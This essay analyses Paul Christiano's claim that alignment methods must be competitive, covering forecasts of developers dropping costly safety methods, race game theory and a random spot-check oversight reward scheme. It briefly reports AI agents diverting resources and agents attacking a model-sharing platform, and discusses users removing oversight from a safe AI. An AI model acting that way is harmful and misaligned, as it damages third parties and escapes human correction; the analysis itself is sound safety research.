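# The claim that AI alignment must be competitive, read as a forecast and as a rule for research

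## What Christiano claimed between 2015 and 2017

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence that tries to do what its operators want. It usually requires extra engineering time or computation, or makes the system perform somewhat worse. A developer who skips it avoids these drawbacks. Between about 2015 and 2017, the researcher Paul Christiano argued in a series of blog posts and a talk that a good alignment method should have almost none of them. He called such a method competitive.

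Read as a forecast, the claim is that developers will abandon safety methods that put them at a large competitive disadvantage, unless a law, a treaty, an agreement or one careful developer's long lead prevents rivals from exploiting it. Read as a design constraint, the claim is that researchers should aim for methods with almost no competitive disadvantage, whatever developers turn out to do. Christiano made both claims, sometimes in the same post.

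For most of this period Christiano was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He took his PhD in learning theory (the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data) in 2017, then worked at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center, according to his biography on AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about risks from AI. He also worked on nearer problems, co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. His blog dealt with a larger worry, which he later explained to AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, using the example of an ordinary bad employee. He said that a world where machines do virtually all the important thinking is closer to having ten bad employees for every living human.

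The index page of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* describes the blog as "Speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported it with a grant. Most of what follows comes from Christiano's insistence that AI systems be both safe and efficient.

### Control, alignment and prosaic AI

The earlier posts are about "AI control", which Christiano first defined in *Scalable AI control* as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, as well as those systems can. His more precise version of the goal was to make AI systems as good at serving human values as they are at pursuing any others, or at least to keep the gap between the two as small as possible. This version already makes control comparative, because an obedient but weak system leaves a large gap if someone else can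 build a powerful system that pursues something else. Christiano conceded that this comparison only makes sense because very different goals share many subgoals, such as acquiring resources, and he proposed measuring performance on those.

In *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, a post of 19 November 2016, Christiano treated the three words as names for increasingly specific problems, with alignment the most specific. By April 2018 he was using "control" for every way of coping with an AI whose preferences might differ from its operator's, and "alignment" for avoiding that difference in the first place. For example, locking an AI inside a very secure computer would be control without alignment.

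The word "prosaic" comes from another post that Christiano published on the same day in November 2016. Prosaic AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match the full range of human abilities) that developers build by scaling known methods, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this above 10%. He thought the most likely route was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. He saw no ready way to make such a reward reflect what people want.

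Prosaic AI matters to the argument about competitiveness because it gives researchers a definite baseline. If known methods are enough, researchers can already write down, at least roughly, the program that a careless developer would run, and ask how much less efficient an aligned version would be. They can't make this comparison for an AI that depends on undiscovered ideas.

### The texts in order

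The surviving copies of the early posts have no publication dates, so their order is inferred partly from cross-references. The bibliography of *On Controllability of AI* (2020) dates one of the blog's posts on human oversight of AI to 20 January 2015, so the blog was running by then.

*Technical and social approaches to AI safety* is probably among the oldest of these writings. It most likely dates from 2015, because Christiano still calls the desirable kind of AI "safe" there, whereas by late 2016 he wrote "aligned". He divided solutions to the control problem into technical and social ones and held that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. If engineers can build AI that is both safe and efficient, the most serious dangers shrink even if society coordinates badly. If they cannot, somebody has to stop people from using AI that is efficient but unsafe. He suspected that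 society could manage a small difference in efficiency but would probably fail to manage a very large one.

In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano urged researchers to look for approaches that they could try on existing AI systems and that would keep working as AI improved. He called such approaches "scalable", using the word informally, and said the concept deserved a fuller treatment. *Scalable AI control* appears to be that treatment, so it is probably the later post. Both probably date from 2015. Taylor and colleagues (2016), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cited a "Christiano (2015c)" on the need for alignment techniques to keep up with more capable systems, and this is probably *Scalable AI control*. Christiano's index of the blog lists both posts and was last edited on 2 February 2016, though entries may have been added to the list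 after that edit.

An example in Christiano's *Scalable AI control* shows how a method can be safe enough but still uncompetitive. Suppose an engineer teaches a car to drive by copying an expert human. The human needs hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the brake lights ahead, and the car copies that delay. However good the learning software becomes, this car will never drive much better than a person, and cars that work out their own way of driving will outperform it.

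In the same post, he guessed that things would turn out fine without any special work on control, because people would become good at making AI do what they want by the time they became good at making it do anything. He studied less fortunate paths because work on them could make trouble less likely and less severe. He stressed that this was a research method and not a prediction about how AI would develop, so at least in this early post, he held the research rule without the matching forecast.

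In a further post, on whether AI could be controlled with little overhead, Christiano replied to commenters who doubted that alignment could ever require so little. He was aiming for a "modest additive overhead" and sketched how to achieve it. People would devote substantial resources to judging the AI's behaviour while they gathered training data, and the finished system would then run without an overseer slowing it down. The post builds on oversight schemes that he had described on the blog from January 2015 onwards, so 2015 or 2016 is a reasonable estimate of its date.

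The November 2016 post on prosaic AI emphasized rivalry. Christiano imagined everyone agreeing to deploy AI only if they had limited its abilities enough to control it, and noted that any party could gain by not fully complying. He thought humanity would probably handle such a situation, but he still found the remaining risk unacceptable.

Two months later, Christiano made the comparison with an unaligned rival the formal statement of the research problem. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano 2017), a January talk that reused the title of the earlier post, began with a "benchmark AI" built from some set of ingredients, such as a particular learning algorithm. The researcher's job is to build an "aligned analog" from the same ingredients. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and it must remain so as the ingredients improve. Each possible AI therefore poses a separate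 problem. On the slide about motivation, Christiano described the consequences of falling short as an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, growing influence for unaligned AI, and a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers got.

Christiano made the claim most fully in a post of 6 February 2017 on directions and desiderata for alignment research. He asked for methods that are secure (they work even under adversarial conditions), competitive and scalable. He admitted that these requirements were very demanding and might be impossible to meet, and he said he would rather have readers attack the strong versions than quietly accept milder ones. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a later guide by another writer, still describes the programme's aim as letting humans build powerful assistants that are "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives".

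### What "competitive" means

The oldest of the definitions is of efficiency. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano called a system efficient if, for the tasks people use it for, it is as cheap and effective as any other system they could build with available technology. He measured this roughly by dividing the system's cost by the cost of the most efficient system for the same task. The efficiency gap is the difference between the two costs. The cheaper system is called the benchmark system, and it need not be aligned.

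Christiano wrote that efficient systems must, in the long run, need only negligible human labour. He had in mind that when software gets cheaper, the cost of human checking grows relative to it. Suppose a shopkeeper pays $100 a month for the best available accounting software and, because she does not quite trust it, $10 a month for someone to check the entries. Her safer arrangement costs 10% more than the software alone. If the price of the software falls to $10 and the checker still charges $10, her arrangement costs twice as much as the software alone, although she is exactly as careful as before.

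By February 2017 Christiano was using "competitive" for an aligned system that is just as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. By this standard, developers should not have to do extra engineering for each new field of application, supply much more data or computation, or give up particular techniques. A developer who adopts a safety rule forbidding a technique may lose nothing at first but a great deal later, if that technique turns out to be the one that works. Christiano observed that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much one gives up.

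Christiano's texts differ on how small the extra cost has to be. *Scalable AI control* says that a technique "would seem great" if it made future systems 1% harder to deploy or needed a constant amount of work for each new problem. The additive overhead in the post on cheap control is a cost that does not grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the AI. In February 2017 Christiano asked for costs that are "sublinear", meaning that if a system takes C resources in total and a(C) of them go into alignment, a(C)/C falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. A fixed cost meets this condition, since $1 million is 1% of a $100 million system and 0.01% of a $10 billion one. A permanent surcharge of 10% does not, even though Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could cope with a gap of that size. He was holding researchers to a stricter standard than he expected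 the world to need, so anyone checking the claim against events has to decide which standard to test.

None of these texts contains the phrase "alignment tax", now the common name for what developers give up to make a system aligned. Christiano was using it by his talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), which discussed ways to reduce the tax, such as designing algorithms that are easier to align from the start and transforming existing algorithms into aligned ones. The phrase seems to have become the usual one by about 2023. The *Alignment Tax* page on the discussion forum LessWrong collects posts going back to November 2017, and the earliest with "alignment taxes" in its title dates from January 2023. The page defines the tax to include developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned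 system, to a tax so high that an aligned system is useless.

### Two reasons for one requirement

Christiano gave two separate reasons for competitiveness in the February 2017 post.

His first reason is that researchers can easily tell when a proposal is plausibly competitive but can hardly tell how large a disadvantage an uncompetitive one will impose. If a proposal forbids some technique, for instance, anyone can see that it is not competitive in general, but no one can say how large a disadvantage the ban will create. Christiano thought the higher standard made it easier to stay honest, because researchers who can't estimate the disadvantage are tempted to assume it will probably be tolerable.

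His second reason is that nobody can use an uncompetitive method unilaterally, because the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Using such a method therefore requires global coordination.

Either reason could hold without the other. If a treaty ensured that every developer would pay whatever alignment costs, the second reason would no longer apply, but researchers would still be unable to say how much a given proposal would cost. The first reason would no longer apply if researchers could estimate the cost of every proposal exactly, but this would not help a careful developer with careless rivals.

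The design-constraint reading comes from the first reason, which concerns what researchers can know about their own proposals, and the forecast reading comes from the second, which concerns what developers will do under competition. The two overlap somewhat, because Christiano also drew advice for researchers from the second reason. He argued that coordination gets harder as alignment sacrifices more efficiency, so researchers should try to make coordination as easy as they can. He expected society to be able and willing, ultimately, to accept some loss of efficiency for reliable alignment, so the forecast applies only to large losses in a world that fails to coordinate.

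## The forecast: costly safety methods will be abandoned

Christiano's forecast rests on four premises, all of which appear in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*:

1. An unaligned system can do the same task more cheaply than an aligned one.
2. Some people will take the saving.
3. Resources that people put into unaligned systems will then grow faster than resources they put into aligned ones.
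4. Coordination can make up for a small difference in cost, but probably not for a very large one.

If all four premises hold and the difference is large, people who insist on aligned systems will lose influence to people who don't. The premises don't establish whether the people who insist on them will also give up their own methods.

### Whether unaligned systems are cheaper

Part of this premise is true by definition, because an aligned system can at best match the benchmark system. The size of the gap is uncertain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a careful company has to pay for, including data collection and curation, testing, and research into social effects. The company also has to release its product later, and sometimes has to sell a worse one, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit.

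However, a user may do better with a less productive system if it is safer. Christiano roughly measured a system's safety by the fraction of its output that the user keeps, with the rest going to whatever else the system pursues. Suppose that, at the same cost, an unaligned system produces $100 of value and an aligned one $90. If the unaligned system diverts 20% of its output, its user keeps $80, less than the $90 from the aligned one. If the aligned system produces only $10, the user does better with the unaligned one as long as it diverts less than 90%. Self-interest can therefore lead users to choose an aligned system that is slightly less productive, provided that they notice what they would lose with the unaligned one.

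The economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) starts from the same point. An AI agent that diverts resources from production reduces its own firm's income, which gives the firm a selfish reason to care about alignment. But agents can also harm other firms, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Investors may not count this damage, so the unaligned system looks cheaper to them than it is.

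At least one current safety method seems to have only a marginal measured effect on a language model's general abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data on which a model first trains, so that the model is more likely to behave well later. This needs no new algorithm. The paper also states that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its cost is low. This is a mild form of Christiano's forecast, but the paper offers it as a reason for the method's design and does not test it.

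*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reported experimental evidence that training language models to succeed with customers, voters or social media audiences can inadvertently make them misaligned. If so, a developer could produce a misaligned model by training it to sell, without ever deciding to save money on alignment.

I don't think either result is strong evidence about the future, because both concern language models of 2025 and early 2026, whereas the forecast is mainly about systems whose work people can no longer check.

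### Why someone would take the saving

Christiano thought that people might choose unsafe systems for several reasons. Some would do so to maximize their own returns. Others might share an unsafe system's goals, value the spread of intelligence for its own sake, or accept a subsidy from someone who did. Researchers have studied the profit motive most.

Companies ordinarily have reasons to make safe products, since customers pay more for them, courts award damages for unsafe ones, and regulators impose penalties. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued that these incentives are weaker for AI than in older industries. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and the company that built it may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who didn't buy the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. A very large disaster could cost more than the company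 can pay, so it has little reason to take the full cost into account. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move abroad to avoid regulation.

Competition makes this worse when coming first is worth more than coming second. A company that cuts its safety work moves faster and improves its expected place in the race. This worsens its rivals' expected places and gives them a reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues called the result a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that all of them had been careful.

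Their analysis uses a simple game between two companies, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose each company gets 6 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does. Now suppose courts or regulators reduce the payoff for being the only careless company from 8 to 5. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 6p if it is careful and 5p + 2(1 − p) if it is careless, so being careful is better whenever p is above two-thirds. If the payoff for being the only careful company also rises from 0 to 1, that threshold falls to one half.

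Askell and colleagues argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, all gain a lot when everyone is careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and all lose a lot when everyone is careless. They used these conditions to explain why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They also compared two industries that regulate themselves in the United States. The nuclear power industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator backs it and can impose sanctions.

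The forecast assumes a race to be first. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want, and some economists hold that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues accepted this and presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, not a prediction.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. That chance could rise to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

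Players often chose Unsafe, even when the risk could reach 90%. The data supported none of the main hypotheses that the two researchers had registered in advance. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choices. In analyses the researchers added afterwards, the best predictor was the rival's previous choice. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had nearly twice the odds of choosing it next. Being behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe play, but that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

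The players in this game bore the risk themselves. An AI company can pass much of it on to others, so real companies may have a stronger incentive to be careless, though their reputations and lawyers may also make them more careful. Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave reasons to expect either. One comment was that market forces will push firms to release models even when they privately expect "outsized harms". Another was that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because of the public and regulatory backlash.

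Still, the premise requires only that some developers or users abandon costly safety methods for the savings, and with enough developers and users, it would be surprising if none did.

### How an advantage compounds

The next premise is that unaligned resources grow faster than aligned ones, which would let a few careless people create a global problem. Suppose people have put 90% of the world's resources into aligned systems and 10% into unaligned ones, and both groups reinvest what they earn. The unaligned group's growth rate is higher by a fraction g, where g is 0.01 for a 1% advantage. When aligned resources have grown by a factor of G, unaligned resources have grown by a factor of G^(1+g). The ratio of unaligned to aligned resources, which began at 1 to 9, has therefore risen by a factor of G^g.

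| Growth advantage of unaligned resources | Rise in the ratio after aligned resources grow 1,000-fold | Unaligned share at that point | Growth in aligned resources before the unaligned share reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07-fold | about 11% | about 10^95-fold |
| 10% | 2-fold | about 18% | about 3.5 billion-fold |
| 100% | 1,000-fold | about 99% | 9-fold |

Christiano himself gave the 1% case in an online discussion, probably in 2015, and concluded that with such a small gap "we can basically wait it out". He reckoned that the world economy had grown about a thousandfold since the year 0, and he expected the whole AI situation to change long before it did so again. The length of the wait depends on the speed of growth. A thousandfold expansion takes about 180 years at 3.8% a year, and would take about 18 if AI made the economy grow ten times as fast.

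*Technical and social approaches to AI safety* contains his best-known figure for large gaps. He wrote that a tenfold advantage in productivity, in the current world, would multiply the proportional influence of unsafe investments by "30x–1,000x" per decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average economic growth or with the returns on other capital investments. He didn't state the rates, but they are easy to recover. If ordinary resources grow continuously at 3.8% a year, roughly the rate of world economic growth, and unsafe ones at ten times that rate, 38%, the unsafe ones gain 34.2 percentage points a year on the rest. Over ten years, this multiplies their size relative to the rest by e^3.42, or about 30. Starting from 7.7%, which is close to the long-run return on shares, gives e^6.93, or about 1,000.

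At the upper end of this range, someone who started with a thousandth of the world's resources would match everyone else combined within about ten years. So Christiano thought that if the gap were tenfold, even a very small amount of unsafe investment could become a major influence.

The weak point is the assumption that the advantage lasts. Rivals copy each other, and the late-mover advantages that Askell and colleagues described would wear away a lead that is permanent in the table. A disaster could also end the process early. In the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any one company destroys what every company hopes to win, so careless companies don't get to enjoy their faster growth. This outcome is bad for careful companies too, but it differs from the one that Christiano's arithmetic describes.

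### Wei Dai's objections to the 1% case

Christiano gave the 1% example in a discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money. Christiano had guessed that a less careful AI might be 1% cheaper, and probably less than that. Dai doubted that the gap would be that small, and that such a small gap would be harmless.

Christiano had noted, in an addition to his own comment, that 1% more productivity brings more than 1% more profit. Dai built on this, pointing out that in many industries the difference between the best firm and the second best already decides who makes a profit and who makes a loss. He argued that AI should make this more extreme, because anyone who can hire a copy of the best system has little reason to hire one that is 99% as efficient.

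Whether a 1% cost gap is dangerous depends on how thin profit margins are. For example, a careful firm that sells goods for $100 and makes them for $98 earns $2. A careless rival with costs 1% lower earns $2.98, which is 49% more. If firms grow by reinvesting their profits, the rival's growth advantage is 49%, and the unaligned share after a thousandfold expansion is about 77% instead of 11%. If the careful firm's costs are $90, the same 1% saving raises profit by only 9%, and the unaligned share ends at about 17%.

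Christiano replied that this leverage works only for firms that sell widely to the rest of the world, and such firms are the easiest to regulate. He then listed ways in which a careful majority could make life slightly harder for the careless:

- a very small tax on everyone, if the proceeds went even marginally more to safe projects;
- rules that force everyone to bear the cost of safety, such as a minimum level of human involvement;
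- less favourable terms of trade, since people prefer to deal with those they trust;
- technology whose design makes it awkward to use without oversight.

Careless developers could move to a friendlier country or to a black market, but if those held only a few per cent of the world's population, the developers would lose the economies of scale that everyone else has. Christiano doubted that any particular item on his list would be important. He thought the majority could very likely win, and that the main question was "whether they care enough to". He said that all these measures become less plausible as the gap grows.

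Dai's other objection was that 1% seemed far too low. If an AI invents an improvement to itself, a cautious overseer will want an explanation that a human can follow, while an incautious one will just switch the improvement on. Dai argued that writing the explanation and waiting for the overseer's decision could take more than 1% of the resources that went into the original invention, and perhaps more than 100%.

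Christiano proposed that the overseer check the AI's decisions very rarely. If the overseer demands a full explanation once in 10,000 decisions, each explanation can take 100 times the resources of the decision it concerns and still add only 1% to the total. Because the AI could not predict which decisions the overseer would examine, it would have a reason to make all of them acceptable.

Dai didn't think this removed the overhead, because to make every decision acceptable, the AI would have to predict the overseer's judgement of each one, including the arguments that might sway it. Christiano thought the AI could usually choose a good action and work out how to defend it only if asked. He added that if an AI could never justify the best plans to its overseer, the scheme would fail regardless of its overhead.

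Dai also asked how outsiders would recognize a project that was skimping, since a fast-moving project might simply be good. He added that a careless user could copy a safe AI and remove the oversight. Christiano said that evasion usually has drawbacks, and that these needed only to outweigh a 1% saving. He suspected that he and Dai were imagining gaps of different sizes.

I think that is right, and it limits what either Christiano or Dai established. Christiano's taxes and rules look adequate if the gap is 1%, at least where profit margins are reasonably wide. But he argued that the gap could be that small by sketching a system nobody had built. If oversight doubled the cost of AI, as Dai thought possible, Christiano's list of small inconveniences would not help much.

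### How much coordination can offset

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano judged that society had a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap but was "pretty unlikely" to handle a tenfold gap. He put no percentages on either judgement and said little about the gaps in between, although the table suggests that even a twofold gap would be dangerous if it persisted and nobody intervened.

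He reasoned that different kinds of coordination could make up for different gaps in efficiency between safe and unsafe systems. AI researchers would mostly prefer to work on projects they thought were good for humanity, which would make safe systems a little better and unsafe projects a little harder to staff. He expected this to cover small gaps. For somewhat larger gaps, regulation in the most efficient countries might be enough, without a worldwide agreement. He would be surprised if international politics could keep people from using unsafe systems that were many times more efficient, a problem he compared to nuclear disarmament.

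Another possibility was a single careful developer with a long lead. If AI developed so fast that the first developer could overtake the rest of the world in a week, a safe version that was one-tenth as efficient would take ten weeks. That might still be fine if no rival was close behind. Christiano didn't think this scenario was likely.

He returned to this difficulty in a 2021 interview on AXRP. If delegating work to AI is far more efficient than any alternative, he said, people don't have a nice way to opt out, even if they dislike the results. Someone who refuses gives up the benefit while everybody else keeps delegating.

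Christiano had also concluded that a competitive alignment method wouldn't remove the need for coordination. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) accepted that solving AI control was "delaying the inevitable" when it came to global coordination. Other destructive technologies would follow, and humanity would eventually have to be able to stop people from using them. He still thought the work was valuable, since it could give the world more time. In the comments on *Recent AI control posts*, his roundup of that month's writing, he added that powerful AI would make this sort of coordination significantly easier.

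Christiano put this argument into a crude formula elsewhere. Let P1 be the probability that the world learns to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and P2 the probability that it does so before the next destructive technology. If no further technology threatened, solving AI control would be worth 1 − P1. If one does, it is worth P2 − P1, because the extra time helps only if the world uses it to learn to coordinate. With P1 at 20% and P2 at 60%, for instance, the value falls from 80 percentage points to 40. Christiano claimed that it would fall by no more than half, which implies that a world that hadn't learned to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of doing so before the next technology. A commenter found this much too high, and Christiano's argument that AI could help with coordination as much as it helps with destruction doesn't seem to justify a probability as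 high as one half.

Christiano imagined a single authority that controlled the most powerful computers, much as states control nuclear technology. In the comments on *Recent AI control posts*, a reader also asked how well such control had worked on North Korea, and Christiano conceded that it had stopped "most but not all" countries. Stopping most people would be enough if unsafe AI were 1% cheaper, but if it were ten times as productive, the few who used it anyway could grow faster than all the rest.

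Recent economic models account for how much developers themselves stand to lose, which Christiano's thresholds leave out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. According to Gan's summary of the model, a high risk rules out perpetual racing, though hidden capabilities make it harder to keep the pace down. Whether firms abandon a safety method could therefore depend on how much they fear a disaster, as well as on how burdensome the method is.

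Gan models three companies that either race or follow a shared rule on how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the shared rule that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months, and the probability is 4.1%. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the benefit is much smaller. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's illustrative scenario, so the results are useful for comparing policies, not for estimating the actual danger.

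Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six leading technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such an agreement can lower the risk somewhat, but it doesn't slow the race, since each company gains as much as before from speeding up. By Christiano's standard, the companies have coordinated on the less burdensome part of safety and left the more burdensome part, delay, to each company's own judgement.

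Some writers think people concede too much when they treat large sacrifices as politically hopeless. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", meaning governments and companies should create the ability to slow down before they know whether they will need it. Otherwise, they would have no plan for surviving if survival turned out to require restraint. This is an argument about what people should attempt, and Christiano could accept it while still expecting the attempt to fail. But it bears on the forecast, because the chance that society can handle a large gap depends partly on whether anyone prepares.

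### Four predictions that people run together

Accounts of AI races often slide from one prediction to another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, moves from safety becoming a competitive disadvantage to other companies facing pressure to match a rival's reduced investment. At least four different predictions are in circulation:

- some developers will skimp on safety;
- those who skimp will displace those who don't;
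- every developer will drop the costly method;
- society will cope with a gap of about 10%, but probably not with one of ten times.

The claim that some developers will skimp on safety is the most likely to be true, but we can infer little from it about the outcome, because a few careless developers may stay small, go bankrupt or get caught. If society copes with a 10% gap in the way Christiano expected, some people will still skimp, but taxes, rules and public disapproval will keep them from growing.

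Displacement and universal abandonment both leave careless developers in charge, but they happen in nearly opposite ways. In the compounding example, the careful 90% stay careful throughout but end up with 1% of the world's resources because the others grow so much faster. In the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described, each company cuts its safety work to match the others. The companies end up in roughly the same places in the race as if all had stayed careful, but their systems are more dangerous.

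The two also work against each other, because a company that copies its rival's cuts removes the rival's advantage and leaves nothing to compound. Fernández Domingos and Han's players behaved more like such companies than like the steadfast 90%, because they tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. Players who were ahead were somewhat inclined to return to Safe, which suggests that the method needn't disappear everywhere, even in a race.

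There is little sign so far that every developer is dropping its safety methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals, but it also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence about how well these work in the long run. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the capability levels companies have published as thresholds for concern differ substantially, and it warned of a potential race to the bottom if nobody sets a common minimum.

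Christiano's early texts mostly support the predictions about displacement and about how large a gap society can handle. The popular version of his forecast, that developers will abandon costly safety methods, also assumes that careful developers will copy careless ones. When a company weakens a safety rule to keep up with a rival, that is evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that the rival would otherwise have taken over the market.

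## The design constraint: research should aim at methods that cost almost nothing

Researchers have to choose which alignment methods to work on long before anyone knows how hard developers will compete. Christiano advised them to start from a benchmark system and look for an aligned version that is nearly as efficient.

### From a benchmark to an aligned version

Christiano found it useful to start from a particular algorithm, work out how it could cause trouble, and then look for a safer variant. He kept a few standard benchmarks in mind for this.

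*Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, his post of February 2017, describes a possible benchmark, an AI that runs a company for profit. Profit is easy to measure, so developers could already write down an objective for such a system, though at the time they could train only very weak versions of it. Nobody has a comparable objective for maintaining law and order, or for helping people understand their own values. An aligned version would have to make about as much money as the benchmark while respecting wishes that profit doesn't measure. If it had to ask its owners to approve every purchase, it might behave well, but it would be too slow to match the benchmark.

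This requirement rules out many methods that look sensible. For example, developers could train 100 models and let the system act only when the models agree. Running all of them takes about 100 times as much computation as running one, and the system will often do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Christiano thought a competitive version would probably have to represent the group of models implicitly, without running each one, and he later dropped the approach from his list. He considered learning from human feedback much closer to working, but still not competitive, because human judgements are expensive and the AI would have to learn from relatively few of them.

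Other researchers adopted the requirement. Evan Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), looked for proposals that were both aligned and competitive. He tested partly for whether the system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He pointed out that doing nothing is quite safe in itself but unacceptable, since it doesn't improve on what would have happened anyway.

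### How small the cost has to be

In his post on cheap control, Christiano aimed for an additive overhead. This is stricter than his 2017 criterion, which lets the overhead of alignment grow as long as its share of the total falls towards zero.

The table compares three invented methods that all start by taking 10% of the total. One always takes the same fixed amount, one takes an amount that grows with the square root of the total, and one always takes 10%.

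| Total cost of the system | Fixed cost | Square-root cost | Constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million (10%) | $10 million (10%) | $10 million (10%) |
| $10 billion | $10 million (0.1%) | $100 million (1%) | $1 billion (10%) |
| $1 trillion | $10 million (0.001%) | $1 billion (0.1%) | $100 billion (10%) |

The fixed cost meets both standards. The square-root cost meets only the 2017 criterion, and the constant share meets neither.

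The 2017 criterion describes a trend, so it doesn't limit the cost at any particular size. A method could use 90% of the first dangerous AI system's budget and still meet the criterion, as long as that share later fell towards zero. Anyone who uses the criterion to judge a method therefore also needs to ask how large the share will be when AI first becomes dangerous.

The criterion also leaves out delay. In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished between competitiveness in resources and competitiveness in date. If an aligned system costs 1% more than its unaligned rival but nobody knows how to build it until two years later, it is competitive only in resources. Kokotajlo was particularly worried about date, because people could build powerful unsafe systems during the delay.

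### Why researchers should aim so high

In the post on cheap control, Christiano thought society could perhaps cope even if aligned AI were twice as expensive, but he still wanted researchers to aim for no overhead.

His main reason for a strict standard was that researchers can't estimate large overheads reliably, and a strict standard means they don't have to. For example, a method that forbids some training technique could have no disadvantage or a tenfold one, depending on how useful the technique turns out to be, and nobody may know that for ten years.

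Christiano defended his other two requirements, security and scalability, in much the same way. Researchers easily become too optimistic about whether a method would survive an adversary, or about how far AI can improve before the method fails. He preferred standards that are clear today even when the future is uncertain. He also thought that a method which works in every situation researchers can foresee has a better chance of working in those they can't. He suspected that many designs with apparently minor inefficiencies would prove completely impractical.

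This argument is more useful for exposing wishful thinking than for ranking methods. The strict standard rejects a method whose overhead would have been 2% along with one whose overhead would have been 2,000%, because researchers can't tell them apart in advance. That is reasonable while there is time to look for something better, but the standard is a poor rule for a developer who has to choose among existing methods next month.

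Christiano saw no fundamental obstacle to meeting his requirements, so he thought there was a significant probability that they could be met or nearly met. If there was an obstacle, he wanted researchers to understand it in detail so that they could choose less ambitious goals intelligently and society could start building the institutions it would need to cope with imperfect alignment.

This pessimism is deliberate. For one version of the research problem, Christiano assumed that reinforcement learning would remain a dominant method in AI and that nobody would get any better at designing rewards. He called the first assumption "plausible though unlikely" and the second implausible. He wrote that thinking about such paths "isn't a prediction" but "a methodological strategy for finding research problems". He compared himself to an engineer working on the safety of next year's car. The engineer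 doesn't stop work just because the finished car will obviously include all reasonable precautions, since the job is to invent them.

### Checking one trial in a thousand

The post on cheap control gives a more exact version of the rare checks that Christiano proposed to Dai. An AI learns by trial and error, and each trial produces an easily measured score, R, such as the money the AI earned. An overseer can produce a much better score, A, by spending several hours on a decision that took the AI a minute and asking AI assistants of similar ability hundreds of questions. Training on R alone would teach the AI to pursue money, but producing A for every trial would take far too much time and effort.

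Christiano's solution was to give the AI the reward R in every trial. In a small fraction e of the trials, chosen at random, the overseer also works out A, and the AI receives an extra (A − R)/e. The average reward is then

R + e × (A − R)/e = A.

Over many trials, the AI therefore earns what it would have earned if the overseer had judged every one.

Suppose that R is 0.8, A is 0.7 and the overseer checks one trial in 1,000. In 999 trials, the AI receives 0.8. In the other, it receives 0.8 − 100, or −99.2. The total is 700, or 0.7 per trial. If each of the overseer's judgements costs 100 times as much as a trial, the checks add 100/1,000, or 10%, to the cost of training.

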